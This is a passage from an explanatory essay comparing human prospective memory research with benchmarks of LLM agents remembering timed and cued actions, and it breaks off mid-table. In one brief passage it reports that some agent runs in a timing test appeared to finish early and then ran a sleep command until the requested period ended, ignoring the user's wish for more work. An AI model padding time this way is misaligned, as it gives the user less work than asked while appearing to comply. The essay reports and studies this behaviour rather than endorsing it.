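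The models were given the time but seldom mentioned it in their reasoning. Cheng and colleagues examined the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of the texts and any word about time in at most 16%. As with the reminders about the cello, the relevant fact was in the context but nothing prompted the models to use it. A general instruction to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and further training produced large gains in several small open models. Training therefore seems able to correct the weakness, and newer models may already do better.

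A countdown can make a large difference when a deadline is close. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had 4, 5 or 6 minutes to negotiate a job offer. Some pairs learned only the total time at the start, while others also saw the seconds remaining at every turn. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the countdown raised the number of deals from 12 in 300 negotiations to 97. The same model could negotiate under a limit, since it reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes.

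Even with the countdown, about two-thirds of the negotiations failed. Repeatedly telling the models to act urgently because the deadline was approaching worked better, although this message contained no figures. The models evidently had trouble turning "137 seconds left" into a decision to accept an offer. The benefit also varied between models and was statistically significant in only 5 of the 10 configurations tested.

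Sehgal and colleagues also told agents to work out the remaining time themselves. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate of deals from 1.7% to 35.7%, above the 23.7% it reached with a countdown in the same batch of tests, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's rate. The agents had some basis for the calculation because the simulation deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and their instructions included this rule. An agent copying a database has no such rule for converting words into minutes.

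### Looking back and looking ahead

Without a clock, models estimate poorly how long a task has just taken them. Garikaparthi asked models for this estimate immediately after each task, with no timestamps in the conversation. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19. On longer jobs with tools, GPT-4o instead underestimated, reporting "30 seconds" for runs of 10 minutes.

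Agents that work with tools usually have better evidence of elapsed time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three recent models in their makers' own scaffolds, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They asked each agent how long each of 23 finished tasks had taken. With the session record intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other clues to the time, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.38 and the other two models' errors rose to about 2.6. Short exam questions accounted for most of the error in Sol and Astra. Without those questions, the factors were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

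Many of the agents estimated elapsed time well because they searched their own records for clock readings and subtracted one from another. Timestamps nearly solve this part of the problem as long as they stay in the context.

Timestamps help less with predicting how long a task will take. Garikaparthi asked four models to predict how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. The median prediction was 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The other two, both small open models, tended to underestimate, and their predictions did not correlate significantly with the true durations.

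He also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They did almost perfectly on randomly chosen pairs, so he selected 26 pairs that were harder to compare, including 11 in which the task with the higher difficulty label was quicker. GPT-5 got only 2 of those 11 right. This is weak evidence that apparent difficulty misled it. A model that guessed would do that badly about 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four guessing models would is about 12%. Some of the differences in duration were also tiny, such as 9.4 seconds against 10.1. Models can apparently tell a long task from a short one, which is often enough for planning an afternoon.

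Newer agents still make large errors when predicting how long longer tasks will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared agents' predictions with actual running times on 222 tasks, including programming, computer use and research. The typical error was a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most predictions were too long. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. An agent that overestimates might leave the cluster idle from 16:15 because it thinks there is no time for another batch. That wastes some money, but an underestimate could keep the agent waiting for a batch long after 17:00.

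### Still running when the moment comes

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work on each task for a set period, from one minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock at any time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%.

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It usually ran over the shortest time requested for each task. When given the longest, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after about a third of the period. When the experimenters asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, compared with 12.1 times for Astra. Fable also did badly in Codex, so the scaffold was not the main cause. In one run with a 75-second limit, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then started counting the 75 seconds from that point. It answered after 15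 minutes.

An agent that stops when it thinks the work is finished will not be running at 17:00 to shut anything down, so running slightly too long is better than stopping early. Astra kept going for at least 95% of the requested time in 97% of its runs, Sol in 87% and Fable in 45%. Even a 5% margin is generous for an action due at a set time, since it amounts to 24 minutes in an eight-hour day. The test was also easier than the Friday shutdown in one respect, because the time limit came at the end of the prompt and applied to the main task, so the agents did not have to remember a separate action while doing something else.

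In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the period was over. Sleeping ignores the user's wish for more work, but it would be a sensible way to wait for 17:00 if the migration finished at 15:00. The agent would have to be sure that no message needed an answer in the meantime.

In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested timed actions more directly in a simulated smart home, where conditions keep changing while the agent thinks. An agent might have to run a device for a certain time, or cancel a scheduled action that has become unsafe. Fifteen tasks had timing requirements. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 met all the timing requirements on 10 of these tasks, and Codex did so on 8, whether it ran Astra or Sol. A difference of two tasks is too small to rank the systems, but each failed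 at least a third of the tasks.

Agents using the Claude Code and Codex scaffolds often scheduled a timed action, but the device was not in the required state at the next checkpoint, or the room did not reach the target conditions by the deadline. With the Hermes scaffold, the agent sometimes never scheduled the action. An agent that starts a heater at 18:00 has missed its target if the room was supposed to be warm by then. To avoid this, it has to estimate how long the heating will take and check the temperature afterwards.

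### Three designs for the Friday shutdown

**The agent has to remember to check.** In the simplest design, the agent has a clock tool and an instruction to shut down the cluster at 17:00. It has to run the test-wait-test-exit loop itself, and it can wait too long between checks. Suppose it checks the clock at 16:30 and starts a batch it expects to take 15 minutes. If the batch takes 45 minutes and the scaffold doesn't call the model until it ends, the agent's next turn comes at 17:15. An error of that size is plausible given the predictions in *AgentTime*, though most of those were overestimates, which are safer here. The agent could imitate people by checking rarely until Friday afternoon, then often, and by starting only short jobs after 16:00. But it would have to remember to do this, because nothing in the batch would remind it.

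The scaffold can put the current time at the top of each new input, so the agent doesn't have to decide to check it. An agent due to act at 17:00 can then act three minutes late if one turn starts at 16:58 and the next at 17:03. It may overlook the timestamp, as the models in Cheng and colleagues' test often seem to have done, but it gets another chance at every later turn, whereas a missed line about validation only moves further back in the log. Timestamps don't help while a long command is running, or if the agent finished at 15:00 and nobody has called the model since. Periodic nudges, which Liu and Gabriel tried in *PM-Bench*, can remind an agent to check, but only if something keeps calling the model.

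On Monday, the agent or the user sets a scheduler to call the model at 17:00 on Friday with a message such as "It is 17:00. Shut down the cluster unless the plan has changed." This turns the time-based cue into an event-based one, so the agent doesn't need to track time. The message is also an unusually good cue because it names the action and arrives when the action is due. Since the scheduler calls the model instead of running the shutdown directly, the agent can first check whether a later message asked it to keep the cluster up and whether validation is still running.

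This design removes the need to watch the clock, but it can still fail in several ways:

- Nobody creates the scheduled call, or the agent creates it with the wrong time. If the user is in New York and the server runs on Coordinated Universal Time, a call set for "17:00" will arrive at noon in winter.
- The call arrives while the agent is waiting for a long command, and the scaffold holds it until the command ends.
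- The scheduler opens a new session without the earlier conversation, so the agent cannot see that the user changed the plan on Thursday.
- The agent has to copy records off the temporary disks first, which takes 40 minutes, so the cluster is still running at 17:40. If the user meant that it should be off by 17:00, the call should have come at about 16:15.
- The agent sends the shutdown command and reports success, but some of the computers stay on.

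The agent can guard against the last of these failures by scheduling a second call for 17:10 to check that the cluster is off.

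## Checking for cues: what monitoring costs and when it misfires

The agent can schedule a call for 17:00 on Friday but not for the moment validation passes, because nobody knows when that will be. If the result appears only on a status page, the agent has to keep opening the page until it changes. Each check takes a turn and adds text to the conversation, and nearly every check shows nothing new. Monitoring burdens people too, and psychologists have disagreed for more than twenty years about what it takes from them.

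### How much an intention slows people down

Rebekah Smith introduced the usual way of measuring monitoring cost in 2003. Participants do the ongoing task both on its own and with an intention to remember, and the cost is any speed or accuracy they lose when they have the intention. In *Looking for cues over time*, about 90 young adults decided whether strings of letters were French words. They took an average of 0.674 seconds per correct answer with nothing else to remember, 0.711 seconds when they also had to press a key every two minutes, and 0.789 seconds when they instead had to press it at strings containing certain syllables. Having to respond to the syllables slowed them by 17%, although such strings appeared only five times in 11 minutes. Everyone did the word task alone first, and practice should have made the later rounds faster, so the order of the tasks probably does not explain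 the slowing.

In another round, participants could press the space bar to see how likely a cue was to appear within the next four strings, which is the closest human equivalent of opening a status page. They looked about twice every half-minute. Their responses slowed a little further, to 0.810 seconds, and they caught 91% of the cues instead of 84%. For some participants the displayed probability rose steadily as each cue approached, and for the others it jumped around until it reached 90%. The steady rise didn't measurably help. Both groups looked at a roughly even rate throughout, whereas the same people checked a clock more often as the target time approached.

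### Three explanations of the slowing

Smith's preparatory attention theory holds that a person will miss a cue unless they are already giving some attention to the possibility of it when it appears, so successful remembering always takes some attention away from the ongoing task. This attention need not be constant. Cohen (2008) reports in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* that Smith and colleagues accept that a person might not think of the intention until they reach the setting where they mean to act.

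Bayen and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which participants judged whether photographs of their campus showed more than five people, and also had to remember to get money at a particular cash machine. Those who saw the photographs in the order of a campus tour slowed less overall than those who saw them in random order, and they slowed more as the tour got closer to the machine.

McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess theory, published in 2000, predicts that an intention will interfere little or not at all with the ongoing task when its cue is focal, because focal cues need no monitoring, and will clearly interfere when its cue is nonfocal. The evidence on focal cues is divided. Smith and colleagues measured interference even with a single focal word, while other experimenters found none.

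Scullin, McDaniel and Shelton (2013), in *The Dynamic Multiprocess Framework*, proposed that people switch within one task between checking for the cue and relying on it to remind them. They check less as time passes without a cue, and a cue or reminder can start them checking again. In *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance*, participants who saw no cues before the final block answered faster from block to block, then slowed down after that block's first cue.

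The two camps have since moved closer together. Smith allows for attention to vary with the setting, and some supporters of the multiprocess theory accept that processing focal cues is not fully automatic. Watching for cues only when they are expected also seems to work. Individual studies had produced mixed results on whether knowing when to expect a cue helps, but Peper and Ball (2023) pooled them in *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory* and concluded that it does.

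Heathcote, Loft and Remington (2015), in *Slow down and remember to remember!*, challenged the assumption in both theories that the intention and the ongoing task compete for limited capacity. They fitted response times with models in which evidence for each possible answer builds up until it reaches a threshold. If evidence for the answer "word" grows by 200 units a second and the threshold is 100 units, the person answers after 0.5 seconds. The answer takes 0.6 seconds if attention has gone elsewhere and the evidence grows by only 167 units a second, or if the person becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 120. Researchers can tell these two causes apart by the error rate, which generally rises when evidence builds more slowly and falls when the threshold is higher.

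Heathcote and colleagues found that an intention had little effect on the rate at which people accumulated evidence for the routine answer, but consistently raised the threshold of evidence they needed to give it. In their delay theory, people hold back the routine answer so that the deferred response has time to come first. For example, if the evidence for a cue takes 0.55 seconds to reach its threshold, the routine answer "word" comes first if it is ready at 0.5 seconds, but the deferred response comes first if "word" is delayed until 0.6 seconds.

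Direct tests of delay theory have had mixed results. In 2013, Loft and Remington made participants wait for a tone before each answer. A specific word usually works better as a cue than the category of animal names, but a wait of 0.6 seconds removed that advantage. Ball, Vogel and colleagues (2020) then ran five similar experiments. Forced delays made no difference in the first three, and in the fourth the advantage persisted even at 2.5 seconds. In the fifth, with 249 participants, the advantage shrank as the delay grew. Ball and colleagues argue that delay theory predicts the largest gains for people with poor control of their attention, but those people gained no more than others.

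Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel, in *Proceeding with care for successful prospective memory*, told some participants to answer cautiously and not to look out for cues. These participants raised their thresholds but remembered no better than people given ordinary instructions, and worse than people told to check every item. Strickland, Loft and Heathcote (2019), in *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory*, reply that the instruction not to look may also have made people less ready to give the deferred response.

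Their newer model gives the deferred response a separate threshold. Changes in that threshold mattered much more for remembering than changes in caution on the ongoing task. They also found some competition for capacity in simulated air traffic control, but none in word decisions. An easy task may leave people with spare attention, so the standard experiment may miss competition that appears when work is demanding.

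### What checking costs an agent

Merely holding an intention adds little to an agent's computation. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether or not its context contains an errand, so the instruction about Dana adds only its own few tokens to each turn. People answer more slowly when they are also looking for a syllable, but language models have no direct equivalent of this slowdown. The nearest equivalent would be extra reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers may write more when it has an errand to consider, and researchers could count the additional tokens.

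Looking things up takes more computation. Suppose an agent opens the status page every 10 turns in a 1,000-turn job, and each result takes 50 tokens. The 100 results total 5,000 tokens, but the scaffold resends each one at every later turn, about 500 times on average, so the model receives about 2.5 million extra tokens. Deleting old results would avoid most of this, and reusing earlier computation would reduce the work of processing the repeated tokens. Results that stay in the conversation also lengthen the text between an instruction and its cue. In *TriggerBench*, unprompted reminders were less frequent when the text was longer.

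Checking can also harm the ongoing work, for example if the agent loses its place in a repair each time it looks at something else. And each time the agent considers whether to write to Dana, it risks a false alarm, wrongly deciding that it should.

The human theories are mostly about noticing cues that are already present, like a syllable on a laboratory screen. An agent needs these queries because it can't notice a result on a page it hasn't opened, so a query is more like a look at the clock. The human findings on event cues therefore apply better to events that already appear in the agent's input, such as a line in the log.

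### How often to look

If an agent checks every *k* steps during a job of *n* steps, it makes about *n*/*k* checks. If an event is equally likely to happen at any step, the next check comes between 0 and *k* − 1 steps later, or (*k* − 1)/2 steps later on average. Over 1,000 steps, checking every 10 steps takes 100 checks and finds the event 4.5 steps late on average. Checking every 100 steps takes 10 checks, but the average delay is 49.5 steps.

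The best interval depends on what checks and delays cost. If each check costs *c* and each step of delay costs *d*, the expected total for one event is

*cn*/*k* + *d*(*k* − 1)/2,

which is lowest when *k* = √(2*cn*/*d*). With checks at 2 cents and delay at 10 cents a step, the best interval over 1,000 steps is 20 steps, for a total of $1.95. Checking every 5 steps would cost $4.20, mostly for checks, and checking every 100 steps would cost $5.15, mostly for delay.

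An agent can often do better than checking at a fixed interval. If validation can't finish before Wednesday, every check on Monday is wasted. The agent could check rarely at first and more often once most tables have passed, as people do with a clock. If the validation service could send its result to the agent, that would be better still, because the agent wouldn't need to check.

An agent can also miss signals that disappear between checks. If a notice stays up for only 5 steps and the agent checks every 20, it will see the notice a quarter of the time.

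The formula also assumes that the agent interprets every check correctly. Suppose instead that it has a 2% chance of writing to Dana by mistake each time it checks and the cue is absent. Checking every 20 steps would produce about one false message, but checking at all 1,000 steps would produce about 20, which could easily cause more trouble than forgetting to write to her.

### A simulated week with hidden cues

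Liu and Gabriel's *PM-Bench*, published in July 2026, tests both looking and acting. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory, in which one circuit of the board stands for a day from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. At each of the 80 steps in the agents' version, the agent reads a short description of the scene. Before it chooses an activity and any deferred actions from the menu, it can query any of 11 hidden channels:

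- a clock, email and a calendar
- a course portal, an appointment portal, a library-hold service and a reservation waitlist
- a price tracker, a bank balance, a shipment and the laundry

The week contains 81 scored tasks. Judging by the published percentages, 42 have a cue in the scene, 24 depend on the clock, and 15 depend on one of the other channels. For example, to "send the library email at 11:50", the agent must check the clock because the scene does not give the time. To "finish the intake form when the portal posts it", the agent must check the appointment portal.

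The program that built the week also gave each day 10 to 12 lures, such as cleaning a mug in the sink. The numbers labelling the menu entries change every day, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them.

At every step, the test defines a due set, which contains the actions that are right at that moment given any cancellations and changes. In one case, the agent must pick up a replacement filter when the hardware counter clears. A later message changes the cue to a follow-up text, so the agent should now pick up the filter when the text arrives instead. Set-F1 compares the due sets with the actions the agent chose. Liu and Gabriel also ran an ideal player that checked every necessary channel, and accepted the week only because that player could complete every task on time.

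They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Mistral Small, and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model went through the same week in several set-ups:

- The single agent had no extra help.
- The to-do ledger was a list of at most five items that the agent rewrote at every step.
- The heartbeat was a periodic nudge that could list channels worth checking but did not reveal whether anything was due. In the optional version the agent could switch it on or off, and in the automatic versions it came every 60 or 30 simulated minutes.
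- In the multi-agent set-up, three subagents watched for events, hidden changes and revised instructions. The scaffold ran every query that any of them suggested, and a coordinator then chose the actions.

The last two of the eight set-ups reused the evidence from the multi-agent runs but replaced the coordinator with a vote. One took every action that a majority of the subagents proposed, and the other took only the actions that all of them proposed.

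### More checking, more wrong actions

The optional heartbeat had the highest average score:

| Set-up | Mean Set-F1 | Hits (of 648) | False alarms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 358 | 199 | 106 |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 358 | 134 | 118 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 398 | 178 | 130 |
| 60-minute heartbeat | 56.6% | 378 | 422 | 172 |
| 30-minute heartbeat | 57.8% | 394 | 489 | 203 |
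| Multi-agent | 45.2% | 274 | 273 | 1,661 |
| Majority vote | 37.2% | 309 | 655 | 1,661 |
| Unanimous vote | 35.3% | 229 | 279 | 1,661 |

The counts are totals over eight runs, one for each model, so there were 8 × 81 = 648 possible hits. Liu and Gabriel published the false alarms and a Set-F1 pooled over all the runs, which together determine the number of hits. If *H* is the number of hits, *A* the number of false alarms and *F* the pooled score, then *F* = 2*H*/(*H* + *A* + 648), so *H* = *F*(*A* + 648)/(2 − *F*). The single agent had 199 false alarms and a pooled score of 59.4%, which gives 0.594 × 847/1.406, or 358 hits.

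The 65.1% figure is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat, although the paper's abstract attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the eight, scored 79.1% in that set-up, 14 points above the average.

The optional heartbeat's lead also depends on one model. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with it, while three of the other seven models did worse with it than without help. Without Qwen3-8B, the optional heartbeat averages 64.1%, slightly below the ledger's 65.0% and only 1.5 points above the single agent. The ledger was the best set-up for three models, the optional heartbeat for two, no help for two, and the 30-minute heartbeat for one. With one run per model on one fixed week, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

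The ledger produced as many hits as the single agent, and its whole advantage came from 65 fewer false alarms. Writing down what was pending and when may have helped the agents reject actions that were not yet due, but it didn't help them carry out more of their intentions overall.

The automatic heartbeats had the opposite effect. Compared with the single agent, the 30-minute version had 36 more hits and 290 more false alarms, or about eight extra false alarms for each extra hit. Some of the 290 may be right actions taken late, which the test also counts as false alarms. But the agents made only 97 more queries, about one for every three extra false alarms. An agent can choose up to eight actions at once, so a single query could have led to several mistakes. Agents may also have often responded to a heartbeat by acting when they should have looked first. The standard prompt may have encouraged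 this, because it tells them they may act if unsure.

The agents did little checking in any of the single-agent set-ups. The 80 steps cover seven days of 15 hours, so they are about 79 simulated minutes apart on average, and either automatic heartbeat could have prompted the agent at most steps. Even with the 30-minute heartbeat, the agents made only about 25 queries per run, while checking all 11 channels at every step would take 880. The evaluator recorded clock checks separately from other queries, so the totals may omit some of them, but the agents clearly left most channels unchecked most of the time.

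### Which cues the agents missed

The hit rates show where the extra checking helped:

| Set-up | Cue in the scene (42 tasks) | Clock (24) | Other channels (15) | Earlier day (7) | Changed instruction (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 79% | 46.4% | 3.3% | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| To-do ledger | 80% | 45.3% | 1.7% | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Optional heartbeat | 84% | 54.7% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
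| 60-minute heartbeat | 77% | 55.2% | 10.8% | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| 30-minute heartbeat | 77% | 60.4% | 15.8% | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Multi-agent | 45.2% | 60.4% | 5.0% | 10.7% | 20.8% |

Each of the 81 tasks falls into exactly one of the first three columns and may also be counted in the last two. The whole-number percentages in the first column are calculated from the totals.

Agents carried out most of the actions whose cue was in front of them, about half of those that depended on the clock, and hardly any whose cue appeared in a channel they had to query. In one run, a library hold became available, but GPT-5.4 did nothing because it never queried the channel that reported it. Nudging agents with a 30-minute heartbeat raised the hit rate by 14 points on clock tasks and 12.5 points on tasks that depended on other channels, and lowered it only slightly on tasks with visible cues. The heartbeat's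 poor overall score therefore came almost entirely from false alarms.

The last two columns rest on very few tasks. The week has only seven tasks with instructions from an earlier day, such as bringing a pickup code when a package locker lights up the following day. The difference between 50.0% and 44.6% is 28 hits against 25, with every model tested on the same seven tasks. The figures for single channels are even less reliable, since some channels had only one or two tasks.

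Even so, no set-up completed more than half of the tasks in either group. In one failure that Liu and Gabriel describe, a message had moved a Qwen3-32B agent's one-off task to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. The agent checked the clock, took the medicine and forgot the one-off task.

### Why 1,661 queries did not help

The multi-agent set-up made about 16 times as many queries as the single agent but scored 15 points lower. It gained 27 hits on clock tasks and 2 on the other hidden channels, but lost about 113 on cues that were visible in the scene and needed no checking. Liu and Gabriel compare this to catastrophic forgetting, which usually means a network losing old abilities when it trains on new material. No training took place here, so the cause must lie in what the coordinator received and how it decided.

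On the channels other than the clock, the majority vote of the subagents scored 20 hits out of 120, while the coordinator scored 6 from the same evidence. So in at least 14 cases, most of the subagents proposed an action that was due and the coordinator did not choose it. Some of those proposals may have been lucky guesses, since the majority vote also took 655 wrong actions. But the coordinator's instructions were to avoid speculative choices and to treat the subagents' advice against an action as "strong caution", which could easily make it reject actions it should have taken.

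The coordinator's prompt describes its input as the current step and the subagents' signals. If an instruction from an earlier day could reach the coordinator only through a subagent, one omission along the way would lose it, which might explain the 10.7% hit rate on those tasks. The multi-agent set-up changed the flow of information and the standard for acting as well as the number of queries, so its low score can't show that frequent checking alone is harmful. A fair test would give a single agent the contents of every channel at every step and change nothing else.

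Liu and Gabriel conclude that the agent must know when to stop checking and how to turn what it finds into the right set of actions. For the message to Dana, the agent must open the status page after validation has finished, decide whether "passed with 12 warnings" counts as a pass and, if it does, send the message once. Checking more often helps only with the first step. For much the same reason, Bei and colleagues, who later used the same test, separate keeping an intention from deciding whether to act on it now.

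### What the agents' results imply for the human theories

Smith's theory is the hardest to test with these results, because it concerns how much the ongoing task suffers, and *PM-Bench* does not measure how well agents do that task. The single agents acted on 79% of the visible cues with about 13 recorded queries each, so they evidently don't need frequent queries to do this. That doesn't contradict Smith, since a model processes the whole scene and the whole menu at every step, and the menu names the actions. A benchmark with a demanding ongoing task, such as debugging, could measure whether pending errands make the work worse. Strickland and colleagues' air traffic results suggest that the task's difficulty would matter.

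The large gap between visible and hidden cues follows from the design of the test and would appear whichever theory were true of people. It resembles the multiprocess theory's division between cues that bring an intention back and cues that a person has to watch for, but people can miss the second kind, called non-focal cues, even when they are in plain view. A cue in an unopened inbox can't remind anyone of anything because no one has seen it.

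The dynamic version gives a more useful prediction, which is that a well-adapted agent would check more often when its surroundings suggest that a cue is near. Agents that could switch the heartbeat on and off did better on average than agents that got it automatically, and the optional version still beat both automatic versions when Qwen3-8B was excluded. This fits Peper and Ball's conclusion about people only loosely, because it doesn't show that the agents chose good moments to check. Researchers could test that by comparing the times when each agent queried a channel with the times when the story gave it a reason to.

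The number of queries has no direct counterpart in delay theory, but the theory's successor, which gives the deferred response its own threshold, describes the heartbeat results rather well. The nudges seem to have lowered the agents' threshold for acting, which brought a few more hits and many more false alarms. The original theory would instead predict that an agent acts more reliably if it takes longer over each step. GPT-5.2's gains from higher reasoning effort in *TriggerBench* are consistent with that prediction. An experimenter could test it properly by showing the same model the same channel contents, varying only how long it reasons before choosing, and checking whether misses fall without a rise in false alarms.

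## Whether intentions fade with delay or with competing work

The user gives the instruction about Dana on Monday, but validation may not pass until Thursday. The retention interval is the time or text between forming an intention and reaching its cue. Intention decay is a fall in the chance of acting on the intention as that interval grows. Over a longer interval, the agent usually also takes more turns and accumulates more text, the work may get harder, and the user may add instructions. Any of these changes could make the agent miss the cue, and each calls for a different remedy. Repeating the instruction might help if too much text has accumulated since Monday, but it would do little for an agent that has too many instructions to follow.

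### What delay does to people

Leung, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of time delay on young adults' prospective memory*, found that prospective memory declined steeply over days. Participants watched letters appear one at a time and judged whether each matched the letter two places earlier. They also had to press "3" whenever the border around a letter was green. They practised both tasks online, then repeated them immediately, a day later or a week later. The experimenters gave no reminder about the green border, even to people who asked.

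| Wait | Cues caught | People who responded at least once | Cues caught by those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 21 of 23 | about 79% |
| One day | 48% | 17 of 23 | about 65% |
| One week | 21% | 10 of 23 | about 49% |

The last column follows from the other two. After a week, more people never responded, and the rest missed about half the cues. Leung and colleagues do not report asking the people who never responded whether they still knew what a green border meant. Some of them may have forgotten the instruction itself, which would be a failure of retrospective memory.

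Experiments with delays of minutes have given conflicting results. Mahy, Schnitzspahn and colleagues (2018), in *The delay period as an opportunity to think about future intentions*, list many experiments in which a longer wait impaired memory for intentions or made no difference, and two in which it helped. One of the two is by Hicks, Marsh and Russell (2000), in *The properties of retention intervals and their affect on retaining prospective memories*. Participants remembered to act more often after 15 minutes than after 2.5, and more often if they had done more activities in between. The same waits did not improve their recall of information. Hicks and colleagues suggested that a longer wait gives people more chances to think of the intention.

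Differences in when the delay comes may partly explain the conflict. Martin, Brown and Hicks (2011), in *Ongoing task delays affect prospective memory more powerfully than filler task delays*, tested delays of 6 to 36 minutes. They separately varied how long people spent on other activities before the ongoing task and how long they worked on that task before the first cue. More time in the ongoing task lowered performance, while more time before it seemed to raise it slightly. People tend to check for a cue less often as time passes without one, so part of the apparent decay may be a drop in monitoring.

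Leung and colleagues' participants waited before the ongoing task began and still did worse, so a delay of days can apparently hurt performance even though a delay of half an hour does not. Reduced monitoring may have contributed here too. Among the people who responded at least once, those with no wait or a one-day wait took longer over the letters when they also had to watch for green borders. Those who had waited a week did not slow down, but there were only ten of them, too few to establish whether reduced monitoring played a part.

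### Busy work and idle moments

Extra work can make people forget an intended action within seconds. In *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (2003) asked participants to press a key after seeing a red screen, but only once they had finished their current set of questions, which took another 5, 15 or 40 seconds. Participants who could concentrate on the questions remembered 92% of the time, compared with 76% for those who also had to listen for pairs of odd numbers. The extra work had already lowered performance after 5 seconds, and longer waits made no measurable difference, so the intention did not gradually fade. Afterwards, everyone could say what the red screen meant.

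However, difficult work does not always make people forget. Between the instruction and the ongoing task, Mahy and colleagues gave 132 students either hard visual puzzles or an easy sorting task. The students who did the puzzles later caught 44% of the cues, and the others caught 19%. Spending 15 minutes on this work rather than 2.5 made no significant difference. Each puzzle took about seven seconds and each sorting decision less than one, so the puzzles probably left more time for thoughts to wander. Of the students who did the puzzles, 65% said they had thought of the intention during the wait, compared with 33% of the others.

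Mahy and colleagues conclude that these thoughts explain the advantage. But the students reported the thoughts only after the test, and those who had done well may have overestimated how often they thought of the intention. The supporting analysis also covers only about half of the students.

Pace may therefore matter more than difficulty. In *Loads and loads and loads*, Meier and Zimmermann (2015) displayed half of the items in a word task for less time, and correct responses to the cues fell from 52% to 36%. Participants held down a key during the task and let go when they noticed a cue. The next key they pressed showed whether they remembered what to do.

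Meier and Zimmermann also varied how much people had to remember. People slowed down more on the word task when the cues came from four categories, such as animals and vehicles, instead of one, but they did not miss significantly more cues. Correct responses fell from 53% to 35% when people had to press a different key at each cue instead of the same key every time. Most of this loss came after people had noticed the cue. Once they had let go of the key, they pressed the correct one 95% of the time in the simpler version and 61% in the harder one, although everyone could recite the instructions afterwards. The harder version also required people to count the cues, so it is not quite equivalent to having several simple errands. Still, the result suggests that people with too much to remember may respond incorrectly even when they notice the cue.

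### Pending intentions come to mind easily

People seem to access a pending intention more readily than other things they have memorised. In *Representation of Intentions*, Goschke and Kuhl (1993) had participants memorise descriptions of two simple activities, then told them which one they would have to carry out later. In a recognition test before they carried it out, participants responded faster to words from that description than to words from the other. Goschke and Kuhl called this the intention superiority effect. It persisted when participants were prevented from rehearsing, and when they expected a recall test on both descriptions. It did not appear when they only had to watch someone else perform the activity. *The Activation of Unrelated and Canceled Intentions* reports the same advantage for a set of unrelated errands, and a disadvantage once people had completed them.

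The effect is compatible with the decline that Leung and colleagues found, because recognizing words about an errand quickly does not guarantee remembering the errand when a green border appears. The advantage also seems to weaken when the chance to act is still some way off, which makes sense because keeping a week's errands active would be distracting.

According to *Let it go*, people may keep an intention active even when they have an external reminder. A model can't keep the instruction about Dana active once the scaffold has moved it from the conversation to a file.

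### What can weaken while an instruction stays in the context

As long as an instruction stays in the context window, the model receives the same text no matter how much time passes. If an agent pauses for two days and no new text arrives, the wait alone cannot weaken the instruction.

Added text can weaken it. Most language models use a calculation called attention, which gives every earlier token a weight each time the model produces a new one. The weights add up to 1, so the instruction competes with everything else in the context. In a simplified version, suppose the instruction is a single token with a relevance score of 5 and each of the *n* other tokens has a score of 0. The instruction's weight is then

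*e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + *n*), where *e*⁵ is about 148.

| Other tokens | Weight of the instruction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% |

The instruction would need a score of about 9.6 to keep a weight of 12.9% among 100,000 other tokens. The loss need not be this severe in real models, which make many such calculations in parallel and can learn in training to focus some of them sharply on instructions. A token's weight is also a rough guide to its influence on the output. Still, the example shows how an instruction can lose influence while its full text remains in the context.

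Early research on long contexts focused mainly on finding facts. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that a model's ability to use a fact depended strongly on the fact's position in a long prompt, and *RULER* (2024) found that performance fell sharply on harder searches. More recent tests show losses even when the model can find the fact. In *TriggerBench*, unprompted reminders became rarer in longer contexts, while direct recall stayed high. Losing an instruction because a summary replaced the conversation and omitted it is a different problem, since the instruction is no longer in the model's context.

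### An extra task in the same prompt

Extra work can make a model less likely to follow an instruction, even in a short exchange. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, published in March 2026, Avni Mittal tested OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on over 8,000 prompts. Mittal started with 90 requests that each contained a rule about the reply's form, such as writing an article entirely in capital letters. Mittal then added a second task to each request, and a program checked whether the whole reply followed the rule.

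| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek | Llama |
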